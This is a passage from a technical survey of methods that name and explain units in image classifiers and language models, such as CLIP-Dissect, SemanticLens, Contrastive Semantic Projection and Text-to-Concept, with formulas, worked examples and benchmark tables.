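The researchers tested CLIP-Dissect on units in the final layer, where each unit stands for one class and so has a known correct name. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name to 58% of the units tested and Network Dissection to 44%, with both using the same images and word list. Hidden units have no known correct names. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen units, the researchers judged 65.5% of the descriptions to be a good match.

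The word list matters as much as the method. For the final layer of a ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng scored how close in meaning the chosen names were to the true class names, with 1 for identical names. The score was 0.42 with the concept list from Network Dissection and 0.53 with 20,000 common English words. It rose to 0.97 with the ImageNet class names themselves, but few people who study a hidden layer will have a list that good.

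CLIP-Dissect also works with whole images. A unit for noses and a unit for eyes are both active on photos of faces, so their columns look alike and the method may give them the same name. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) points out this problem and avoids it by naming units from crops.

### SemanticLens

The article on SemanticLens appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German research institute that developed the method. The numbers below are from the January 2025 preprint.

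The method starts with the images that activate a unit most, usually 30 of them. CRP shows which parts of each image the unit responded to, and SemanticLens crops away areas that score below 1% of the highest attribution value. For vision transformers, which CRP did not yet cover, Dreyer and colleagues used enlarged activation maps instead. CLIP's image encoder then turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit:

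$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of crops for unit $k$ and $F$ is the image encoder. Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that differ from crop to crop.

CLIP's text encoder turns each candidate word into a vector $\vartheta_t$, with the word placed in templates such as "an image of a close up of" followed by the word. The same templates without a word give an empty-prompt vector $\vartheta_\varnothing$. The score for a word is

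$$a_k(t) = \cos(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)$$

The unit gets the word with the highest score, or no name if that score is below a threshold, which was 0.025 in one of the paper's analyses. Suppose a unit's cosine is 0.27 with "beak", 0.25 with "feather" and 0.22 with the empty prompt. Subtracting the empty prompt's cosine gives scores of 0.05 and 0.03, so the unit is named "beak". If the cosine with the empty prompt were 0.26, the best score would be 0.01 and the unit would stay unnamed. For a given unit, the same amount is subtracted for every word, so the subtraction affects whether the best word reaches the threshold but not which word is best.

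The same vectors can also be used to find units that match a given word. Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 for "person" and found, among others, a unit for dark skin that the network used to recognise steel drums. A search for "watermark" found units like those Achtibat and colleagues had come across while looking through example images.

A unit's name does not show whether the network uses the unit for a particular class, so SemanticLens takes that information from CRP's relevance scores. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. Several relevant units matched the spurious list, including units for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers then generated pictures of these things without an ox. When a picture contained only one of the three, the network's "ox" score was easy to distinguish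 from its score on real oxen. When pictures contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. In this case, the researchers used the names to correctly predict the network's behaviour.

Averaging works less well for polysemantic units. If half of a unit's crops show cat faces and half show the fronts of cars, the average lies between the two and matches neither word closely. SemanticLens can flag such units by sorting the crops into two clusters and comparing the clusters' average vectors. The lower the cosine between them, the more likely the unit has two meanings. In user studies with more than 200 participants, this and the paper's other measures of interpretability had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

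### How accurate are the names?

Since hidden units have no known correct names, Dreyer and colleagues tested the names with generated images. For each word on a list, an image generator produced 40 pictures. If $a_k(t)$ now stands for the unit's average activation on the pictures of word $t$, the score for a name is

$$\phi(k,t) = \frac{a_k(t) - \min_{t'} a_k(t')}{\max_{t'} a_k(t') - \min_{t'} a_k(t')}$$

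A score of 1 means no other word on the list produced pictures that activated the unit more. The comparison covered 200 units in the last feature layer of each of five ImageNet classifiers, with three word lists. It included INVERT, a method that needs labelled images. The table shows averages over the five networks.

| Method | Object parts (531 names) | Mixed concepts (1,344 names) | ImageNet classes (1,000 names) |
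|---|---|---|---|
| Random names | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| INVERT | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| SemanticLens | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

SemanticLens did best on object parts, where cropping should help most. It averaged 0.54 over all three lists, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.58 with the same version of CLIP. Its weak results came mainly from the VGG networks, which have many polysemantic units. So the advantage of SemanticLens is more that it connects names to search and relevance scores than that the names are better.

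The methods beat random names by much less in early layers. With the mixed list, the best method scored about 0.6 in the first two of a ResNet-50's four blocks, where random names scored about 0.5. In the last block, the best method scored 0.49 and random names scored 0.09. The words on the list probably don't suit the early layers, so a unit there responds to most of them about equally.

### An audit of a melanoma classifier

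Dreyer and colleagues also used SemanticLens to check a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and change over time. The researchers listed phrases for each of these signs, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and also listed things that should not matter, such as rulers, hairs and band-aids. A version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions supplied the vectors.

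The network had units for several of the medical signs, but also for a measuring scale, blue band-aids and red skin. The relevance scores showed that it relied strongly on band-aids and red skin to predict "not melanoma". It used the measuring scale slightly more for "melanoma".

The researchers then tried two repairs. One was to remove the 40 units, out of 512 in the layer, that they had labelled as spurious. The other was to retrain the network after deleting photos with these artefacts and pasting artefacts onto other photos at random. Both raised accuracy on clean test images, especially for melanoma, where it went from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when the researchers added a red tint to the test images, the pruned network's accuracy on the non-melanoma images still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. Naming the units helped find the problem,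 but removing them did not solve it, probably because other units carried some of the same information.

### When two things appear in the same pictures

A unit's top images can all contain something that has no effect on the unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons. If cats often sit in the cartons, the images also match the word "cat", and a naming method may choose that word. Cropping helps only if the crop leaves out the cat, which is difficult when the cat is inside the carton. Adding more images of the same kind would not help.

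An image of a cat without a carton can help test the name "cat". If the image doesn't activate the unit, the name is probably wrong. An earlier method, FALCON, used such contrasting images. It collected words for the activating images and for similar, weakly activating ones, then deleted the words that appeared in both lists. According to Bouanani and colleagues, this is brittle because deleting a partly right word can leave worse ones. Only about 20% of units met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, so its developers turned to groups of units.

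Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) keeps the idea but subtracts vectors instead of deleting words. For each of a unit's top images, it finds the image that CLIP considers most similar among those that activate the unit less than average. Let $p$ be CLIP's vector for the top image and $n$ its vector for the contrasting image, both of length one. The corrected vector is

$$v = p - \gamma\,(p \cdot n)\,n$$

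where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. At $\gamma = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\gamma = 1$ everything in $p$ that points along $n$ disappears. CSP then averages the corrected vectors, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more, and picks the word that matches the result best.

Suppose that "carton" and "cat" are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The top image is $p = 0.6\,\text{carton} + 0.8\,\text{cat}$, and the contrasting image is pure cat. Then $p \cdot n = 0.8$, and the corrected vector is

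$$v = 0.6\,\text{carton} + 0.8(1-\gamma)\,\text{cat}$$

| Subtraction strength $\gamma$ | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

"Carton" becomes the highest-scoring name once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25. The example is favourable because the contrasting image contains no trace of a carton. In general, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-(p \cdot n)^2}$. If the two images have a cosine similarity of 0.96, only 0.28 of the original length remains, and small accidental differences between the images can determine the name.

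Both outcomes occurred in practice. One unit's top images nearly all showed spiders, and the older methods named it "spider" or "garden spider". CSP named it "spider web", and generated pictures of webs activated the unit much more strongly. The older methods correctly named another unit "elephant". Its contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat, so full subtraction removed much of what elephants share with other animals, and CSP named the unit "elephant tree", which is a plant. At $\gamma = 0.5$, CSP named it "African elephant".

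### What the quality measures reward

Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units in each of four models, two of them ResNets and two sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations. They used three measures of label quality:

- **Activation on generated images** is the unit's average activation on pictures generated from the name, as a percentage of its highest activation on real photos.
- **AUC** is the probability that a picture generated from the name activates the unit more than a random photo does. Guessing gives 0.5.
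- **Simulation correlation** is the correlation, over real photos, between the unit's activation and how well the name fits each photo according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

The table shows averages over the four models, with ImageNet-21k class names as the word list. The Linear Explanations method fits a linear model to a unit's whole range of activations.

| Method | Activation on generated images | AUC | Simulation correlation |
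|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 39.5% | 0.85 | 0.244 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 1$ | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |

CSP did best on the first measure, tied on the second and came second on the third. How the subtraction is done seems to matter. On the ResNet-50, CSP reached 34.4% on the first measure, compared with 29.6% for a simpler method that subtracts each word's score on the contrasting images from its score on the top images. SemanticLens, which uses no contrasting images, reached 28.2%.

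How much CSP's lead matters depends on the measures used. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a unit that responds to pets to illustrate the problem. In a test set of six images, the unit activates on a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
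|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When researchers show people a unit's top images and ask whether a name fits, they measure the share of activating images that fit the name. For a unit that activates on pets, this share is as high for "animal", which is too broad, as for "pet". Measuring the share of fitting images that activate the unit doesn't rule out names that are too narrow, because "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". Of the three measures, only intersection over union is higher for "pet" than for all the other names.

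Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for any measure. Starting with the labels that mark which images show the correct concept, they either removed half at random, to imitate a name that is too narrow, or added extra ones, to imitate a name that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 measures, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC failed, and so did the difference in average activation between images with and without the concept. Passing is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a measure is good.

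Of CSP's three measures, only simulation correlation is of a type that passed, and CSP scores clearly below Linear Explanations on it. Bouanani and colleagues note that Linear Explanations has an advantage on this measure because its training objective is close to it. Activation on generated images was not among the 18 measures, but it has the same weakness as the third column of the pet table. Pictures of dogs would activate the pet unit fully, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". The SemanticLens scores in the previous table also have this weakness. There is therefore better evidence that CSP finds names whose images activate a unit strongly than that those names have the right breadth.

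CSP also had trouble with medical images. Bouanani and colleagues applied it to 64 sparse-autoencoder latents from a skin-lesion model and measured only the simulation correlation, because no suitable image generator was available. With the dataset's eight diagnoses as the word list, full subtraction scored 0.12, against 0.18 for SemanticLens and 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. The top images and the contrasting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so the subtraction also removed most of the useful signal. Eight diagnoses are also a poor vocabulary for units that respond to things like hair. After a vision-language model suggested more names, CSP scored 0.25 with $\gamma = 0.5$, the best of the methods tested, but only 0.22 with $\gamma = 1$.

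### Finding names that are not on the list

Contrasting images also help produce candidate names. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model nine top images for each of 200 units and asked for three concepts that the images shared. In a second version, they added nine contrasting images and asked for concepts present only in the first set. The number of different names among the 600 answers rose from 390 to 529. One unit's top images showed women in various settings, and its contrasting images mostly showed men. Given both sets, the model consistently suggested concepts related to women rather than to human activities in general. Adding the new names to the word list raised CSP's average activation on generated images from 40.9% to 45.0%, although names suggested from the top images alone had already raised it to 43.9%.

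*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) goes further by testing each suggested name on the unit before making the next suggestion. A language model receives a list of names with the unit's average activation for each and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of it, the network processes them, and the new name joins the list with its average activation. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader name based on the best three. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the broader suggestion was "physical exercise".

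For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's names had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. This test favors LINE because it uses generated pictures, and LINE searches for names whose generated pictures activate the unit. The names' average correlation with the unit's activations on images was only 0.08, though that was the highest of the four methods compared. Even the best names therefore explain little of how a unit's activation varies from image to image.

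### Units that respond to something missing

All these methods start from what is present in the images that activate a unit, but some units are active partly because something is absent. According to *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and some other source of positive activation, as in the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If $x_1$ detects fur and $x_2$ detects a long snout, the result is high for furry things without a long snout. The top images would all show fur, so "fur" would look like a good name, but it would leave out the unit's response to the absence of a long snout.

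To find out whether trained networks contain such units, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a corner of each image and measured the unit's activation again. The patches came from random images, the images that activated the unit most, or those that activated it least.

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
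|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

Random patches lowered the activation only slightly, so covering a corner of the image can't explain the large drop caused by the least activating patches. In VGG-19, those patches lowered the activation by about two thirds, even though the pattern that had activated the unit was usually still in the image. The effect was smaller in the vision transformer.

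Absence seems especially useful for telling similar classes apart. In a ResNet-50, parts of Border Collies activated one channel that mattered for the class "Border Collie", while parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed it. This evidence comes from individual channels, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

To find concepts that suppress a unit, Hesse and colleagues also collect the images that activate it least, using its value before the ReLU. After the ReLU, an image with no fur and an image with fur and a very long snout would both give zero, which would hide the snout's suppressing effect. CSP's contrasting images, by comparison, need only resemble the top images and activate the unit weakly. CSP may subtract a suppressing concept, but the name it chooses still describes only what is present.

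The researchers recommend also computing attribution maps for a class score on images of other classes. For example, a map of the "Border Collie" score on a photo of a Leonberger can show, as a region of negative attribution, that the Leonberger counts against the prediction. A map of a Border Collie photo can't show this because the photo contains no Leonberger. Attribution maps are noisy, so a negative region is not proof by itself. Computing the extra maps also roughly doubled the computation in the paper's training experiment.

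An experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows why absence matters for correcting a classifier. They pasted a colourful patch onto every benign image in a set of skin-lesion photos and left the malignant ones unchanged. To stop a network from relying on the patch, they added a penalty to its training loss for any attribution to it in the "benign" score. The network could still learn that an image *without* a patch is malignant, so a second version also penalised attribution to the patch in the "malignant" score on the same benign images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two classes.

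| Training | No patches in the test images | Patches only on malignant test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both scores | 81% | 59% |

A network trained without any patches also reached 81% on test images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that the second version removed the bias. The last column suggests that some bias remained, because the network with both penalties correctly classified only 43% of malignant images with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one.

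## Translating a model's features into a space shared with text

A learned map can turn a classifier's whole feature vector into a vector in CLIP's space. An analyst can then compare that vector with any phrase that CLIP can encode, without first choosing a unit. Naming units one by one works badly when many units share a concept, because the concept's name doesn't fit any single unit.

### A linear map fitted by least squares

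Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fitted such a map by linear regression. They ran the ImageNet training images through both the classifier and CLIP, which gives two vectors for each image, and chose the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| W^\top f(x) + b - g(x) \right\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of images, $f(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector and $g(x)$ is CLIP's image vector. Both networks stay fixed, and the regression needs no captions or concept labels. The researchers kept the map linear because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the features it translates.

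To look for "red food", one puts the phrase into templates such as "a photo of", averages CLIP's text vectors, and computes the cosine similarity between the average and $W^\top f(x) + b$. Each new phrase requires only a pass through the text encoder. The regression uses no text, so the method relies on CLIP placing matching images and texts close together.

The map can also run the other way, from CLIP's space to the classifier's. *Text2Concept*, a shorter version of the work by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, describes fitting a layer that predicts $f(x)$ from $g(x)$ and then feeding it CLIP's text vector for a phrase. The output is a concept vector in the classifier's space, like those TCAV learns from example pictures. This worked less well than translating the image features, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than those of most of the classifiers. Another likely reason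 is that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of its space, so a map fitted to images has to extrapolate when it receives text. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses maps in both directions and reduces the gap between image and text vectors by subtracting the mean from each kind.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the image-to-CLIP map by using it to classify images from class names alone. On a task with 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85%. Most models were better at recognising colours than the CLIP model they had been aligned with. On handwritten and printed digits, most did little better than guessing, probably because telling digits apart is of little use for ImageNet photos.

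They also scored 28 attributes, such as parts and textures, in the RIVAL10 dataset, with an average AUC of 0.8. A linear classifier given only these scores classified 93.8% of images correctly, compared with 94.5% for one given the true attribute labels. Since the scores were fairly rough, this small gap suggests that they also carry other information about the class. High accuracy in such a classifier is therefore weak evidence that its concept scores measure the concepts they are named after.

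In a final test, the researchers translated a classifier's weight vector for each class into CLIP's space and used the language model GPT-2 to produce one word for each. Crowd workers found the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the classifier. The question was lenient, because "animal" would be relevant to every breed of dog.

### Training concept vectors from CLIP's scores

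A concept vector can also be learned without any map between the two spaces. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, pass a common pool of unlabelled images, called probe images, through both models. CLIP scores each image against the phrase, and training adjusts a vector $v$ in the classifier's space until it gives similar scores:

$$L = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} \big( \cos(v, f(x)) - \cos(t, g(x)) \big)^2$$

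where $R$ is the set of probe images and $t$ is CLIP's text vector for the phrase. Only $v$ changes during training.

This simple version did worse than ordinary concept vectors because cosines in the two models have different ranges. Suppose CLIP's scores for "skyscraper" average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while typical cosines in the classifier's space average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An image that CLIP scores at 0.24 is a strong match, but a cosine of 0.24 in the classifier's space would be unusually low. Huang and colleagues therefore rescale each CLIP score $s$ before using it as a target:

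$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\, \sigma_{\text{target}} + \mu_{\text{target}}$$

The 0.24 is two standard deviations above CLIP's mean, so it becomes 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.70. The concept vector does not exist yet, so the researchers estimate $\mu_{\text{target}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{target}}$ from the cosines between pairs of probe images in the classifier's space.

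The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on Broden, the labelled dataset behind Network Dissection. Concept accuracy is how often the vector correctly separates images with the concept from images without it. Class similarity is 100 times the cosine between the concept vector and the gradient of a class score, for classes and concepts with related names.

| Concept vector | Concept accuracy | Class similarity |
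|---|---|---|
| Original, from example pictures | 71.3% | 7.2 |
| Text-to-Concept | 72.4% | 8.7 |
| LG-CAV, raw CLIP scores | 67.5% | 6.0 |
| With rescaled scores | 74.2% | 16.9 |
| With several phrasings per concept | 75.6% | 20.5 |
| With weighted probe images | 76.5% | 26.1 |

Rescaling accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The weighting in the last row favours probe images whose similarity to known pictures of the concept varies little, so the best result depends on those pictures as well as text. Class similarity is also a doubtful measure of quality, because a classifier may not rely on the concepts that its class names suggest. If it relied on the background instead, a correct vector would score low.

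### Visible things and decisive things

A map fitted to whole-image features translates everything the features contain, including what did not affect the prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) shows a photo that a classifier labelled "cat" but for which Text-to-Concept returned "cushions". The cushions took up much of the picture but did not explain the label.

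A toy classifier with two units shows how this happens. One unit detects whiskers, with an activation of 1, and the other detects cushions, with an activation of 3. The map sends them to CLIP's directions for "whiskers" and "cushions", which are at right angles in this example. The translated vector has a cosine of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ with "cushions" and $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with "whiskers". If the class weights for "cat" are 2 for whiskers and 0 for cushions, the "cat" score comes entirely from the whisker unit, but the best-matching phrase is "cushions".

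Yamauchi and colleagues' method, TEXTER, uses attribution to pick out the decisive units before translating anything. It scores each unit $j$ with Integrated Gradients, applied to the units' activations $z$ rather than to pixels:

$$s_j = z_j \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial F_c\big(\tfrac{m}{M} z\big)}{\partial z_j}$$

where $F_c$ turns the activations into the score for class $c$ and $M$ is 100. In the toy classifier this gives 2 for the whisker unit and 0 for the cushion unit. TEXTER keeps the six units with the highest scores and generates a *concept image*, an artificial picture optimised to activate them strongly. It passes this picture through the classifier, translates the resulting features with the same kind of linear map as Text-to-Concept, and returns the three closest phrases. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

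The method depends on the concept image preserving what mattered in the photo. To check this, Yamauchi and colleagues made concept images for 1,000 ImageNet photos and counted how often the classifier gave a concept image the same label as the original photo. They compared images made from the classifier's own units with images made from sparse-autoencoder latents.

| Classifier | Own units | Sparse-autoencoder latents |
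|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| DINO vision transformer | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder is essential for transformers but does some harm for convolutional networks. Keeping the label is only a minimum condition, though. The optimisation starts from the chosen units rather than the photo, so a concept image can include patterns that activate those units but were absent from the photo.

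The evidence that TEXTER's phrases are better is weaker. On 100 photos with a ResNet-50, CLIP's average similarity between phrase and concept image was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-to-Concept and 0.205 for phrases chosen at random. But TEXTER selects its phrases to match the concept image, so this measure favors it. TEXTER is also limited by its list of candidate phrases. For each predicted class, a language model supplies 100 phrases describing the class, and a vision-language model that sees the photo adds 30. If a classifier relied on a faint watermark, the right phrase might not be among them.

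Canizales and colleagues test the importance of concepts by erasing them from the feature vector. One of their erasure methods searches for the vector most similar to the original that is at right angles to the vectors of the erased concepts. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when every other concept on the list is erased, and necessary if erasing the set changes the prediction. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, which suggests that the setting could support the prediction. Unlike TCAV, the test can consider several concepts together, but erasing one concept may also change the strength of others.

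### Fixing the names before splitting up the features

Another group of methods describes a classifier's activations as sums of a few components and then determines which components matter. The components usually have no names until a person looks at them. Language-anchored decomposition (LAD), from *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, sets the names first.

For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. CLIP then locates each phrase in each image. The procedure draws a small red circle at one position of a grid, often 7×7, has CLIP score the marked picture against the phrase, and repeats this for every position. The scores form a matrix $S$ with one row for each position in each image and one column for each phrase. A matrix $A$ holds the classifier's activations, with the same rows and one column for each channel. LAD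 then solves

$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| A - S W^\top \right\|^2$$

With $S$ fixed, LAD learns only $W$, which contains a weight for each channel and phrase. For example, if "pointy ears" scores highly where channel 7 is active, channel 7 gets a large weight for that phrase. For a new image, LAD keeps $W$ and solves for the non-negative maps that best reconstruct the classifier's activations. The final maps therefore come from the classifier's features rather than directly from CLIP.

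The faithfulness test works like the insertion and deletion tests described earlier, but uses components instead of pixels. The deletion score here measures how much the prediction worsens, so higher scores are better for both insertion and deletion. The table shows results for a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes. The methods FACE, CRAFT and ICE produce unnamed components.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
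|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| LAD with learned maps in place of CLIP's | 0.942 | 0.507 |

In the last row, where the researchers let the maps vary freely, the components still rebuilt the activations well enough to keep every prediction, but removing the top ones did much less damage. The phrases evidently steered the method towards components that the classifier depends on. They are not the only way to find such components, since FACE, which fits its components to the classifier's outputs as well as its activations, scored higher on deletion without any names. On photographs of the retina, with a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, LAD scored higher than FACE on deletion, 0.954 against 0.863.

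These scores show that the components matter, but they would be just as high if the phrases for two components were swapped. CLIP's mistakes may average out if they vary from image to image, but if CLIP consistently confuses one part with another, a component that affects the prediction keeps the wrong name. The percentage that LAD reports beside each phrase is the phrase's share in rebuilding the activations, not its share of the class score.

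### A branch that imitates CLIP

The methods above mostly work on one layer, often the last. Colours and textures may be easier to find in earlier ones. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, pool the channels of every convolutional block, join the results into one long vector $z$, and train a small added network $h$ to turn it into CLIP's image vector. The training loss is

$$L = \left\| h(z) - g(x) \right\|^2 + \lambda \big( h(z) \cdot t - g(x) \cdot t \big)^2$$

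averaged over ImageNet images and, for the second term, over a list of phrases with text vectors $t$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.001, and training also works without the second term, in which case it needs no list.

CE-FAM locates a concept by applying Grad-CAM to the score $h(z) \cdot t$ instead of a class score, which gives one map per layer. To choose a map, the method replaces a layer's most important channels with an average value, one at a time, and measures how far the concept score falls. It uses the map from the layer with the largest effect. Applying the same procedure to the class score measures how much the concept contributed to the prediction.

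Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the maps with hand-drawn regions in Broden. They rescaled the overlap so that a random map scores 0 and an ideal map scores 1, and counted a score above 0.5 as a hit. They compared their method with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, a later method that also matches concepts to single units.

| Classifier | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.5% | 4.8% | 14.9% |
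| ResNet-18 | 7.1% | 3.8% | 15.9% |
| Vision transformer | 1.3% | 1.7% | 19.3% |

Combining channels helps, especially in the transformer, but more than four fifths of the maps still miss. Whole objects are much easier. On ImageNet images with outlined objects, CE-FAM's hit rate for the ResNet-50 was 74.4%, compared with 67.4% for WWW. Colours were an exception. When each method was allowed its four best maps, CE-FAM found 11.4% of colours and CLIP-Dissect found 27.0%, so a single channel may be enough for some simple concepts.

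The researchers checked the contribution scores only on individual examples, since nobody knows the true contributions. In one, a ResNet-50 misclassified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and covering the yellow regions corrected the prediction. This tests one explanation but doesn't show how often the scores are right. The added network is also nonlinear, so it can combine the classifier's features into a concept that the classifier itself never computes.

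### Matching activations with predictions as well as images

All the maps so far learn from the image that went in. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, argue that a unit's meaning also depends on what comes out. They train a linear map $E$ from a layer's activations $a$ to CLIP's space with two contrastive losses of the type that CLIP itself uses:

$$L = L_{\text{con}}\big(E(a),\, t(\hat{c})\big) + L_{\text{con}}\big(E(a),\, g(x)\big)$$

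Here $\hat{c}$ is the class that the model predicts, right or wrong, and $t(\hat{c})$ is CLIP's text vector for it. If a classifier mistakes a sea anemone for a feather boa, the first term pulls the activations towards "feather boa" and the second pulls them towards the photo of the anemone. Training used 100,000 ImageNet images. To name a single unit, the method sets all the other activations to zero, applies $E$, and selects the phrase whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

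In the same final-layer test that Oikarinen and Weng used, MICLIP gave every unit its correct ImageNet name, while CLIP-Dissect named 95.6% correctly in the ResNet-50. This test is easy for MICLIP because its loss ties activations to those names. The interventions are more convincing. For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues found the five best-matching units in an intermediate layer, then doubled their activations or set them to zero. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

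| Units and method | ResNet-50, doubled | ResNet-50, zero | Transformer, doubled | Transformer, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, CLIP-Dissect | +3.1 | −12.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Neurons, MICLIP | +5.3 | −17.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Latents, CLIP-Dissect | +2.3 | −7.3 | +5.0 | −27.8 |
| Latents, MICLIP | +3.9 | −11.0 | +5.6 | −32.0 |

MICLIP found units with a larger effect than CLIP-Dissect did, except among the transformer's neurons, where neither method found five neurons that made a difference. As with TEXTER, a sparse autoencoder made the transformer tractable. In the ResNet-50, choosing the latents with the highest activations did slightly better than MICLIP, at +4.3 and −12.0.

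Shi and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two losses. For ImageNet classes, the loss on predictions alone did slightly better than both together in the ResNet-50 and the transformer. For texture names not included in training, tested on latents of CLIP's image encoder, the loss on images alone did best. Removing the latents it chose lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the full method and 3.0 for the loss on predictions. Combining the losses is a compromise between the two settings, although Shi and colleagues call it essential. Most of the interventions also concern whole classes, so they provide little evidence about whether the method can find the units behind "beak".

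### A labelled reference space for language models

Language models have no ready counterpart to CLIP, because a text about chess does not come with a vector that stands only for the concept "chess". *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder whose latents already have descriptions. Its main reference space, called a Concept Atlas, has about 16,000 latents from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with descriptions from automated labelling.

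To interpret another language model, they run the same 500,000 text sequences through both models and record each unit's highest activation in each sequence. This gives a matrix $A_s$ for the new model and a matrix $A_c$ for the atlas. They then look for the matrix $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T} \left\| A_s - A_c T^\top \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T T^\top = I$$

Under this condition, known as orthogonal Procrustes, the map can rotate or reflect the space but cannot stretch some directions more than others. Each row of $T$ describes one unit of the new model in terms of the atlas's latents. A query for "chess" is a vector with a 1 for the chess latent and 0 elsewhere, and a query can combine several latents. The units that best match a query are those whose rows of $T$ have the highest cosine similarity with it.

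In one test, Puri and colleagues used 454 units from a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, having already checked what each unit meant. For each unit, they wrote a query from texts about its concept and tried to find the unit again. The score is the average of one divided by the correct unit's rank, so it is 1 if the correct unit always comes first.

| Way of fitting the map | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.97 |
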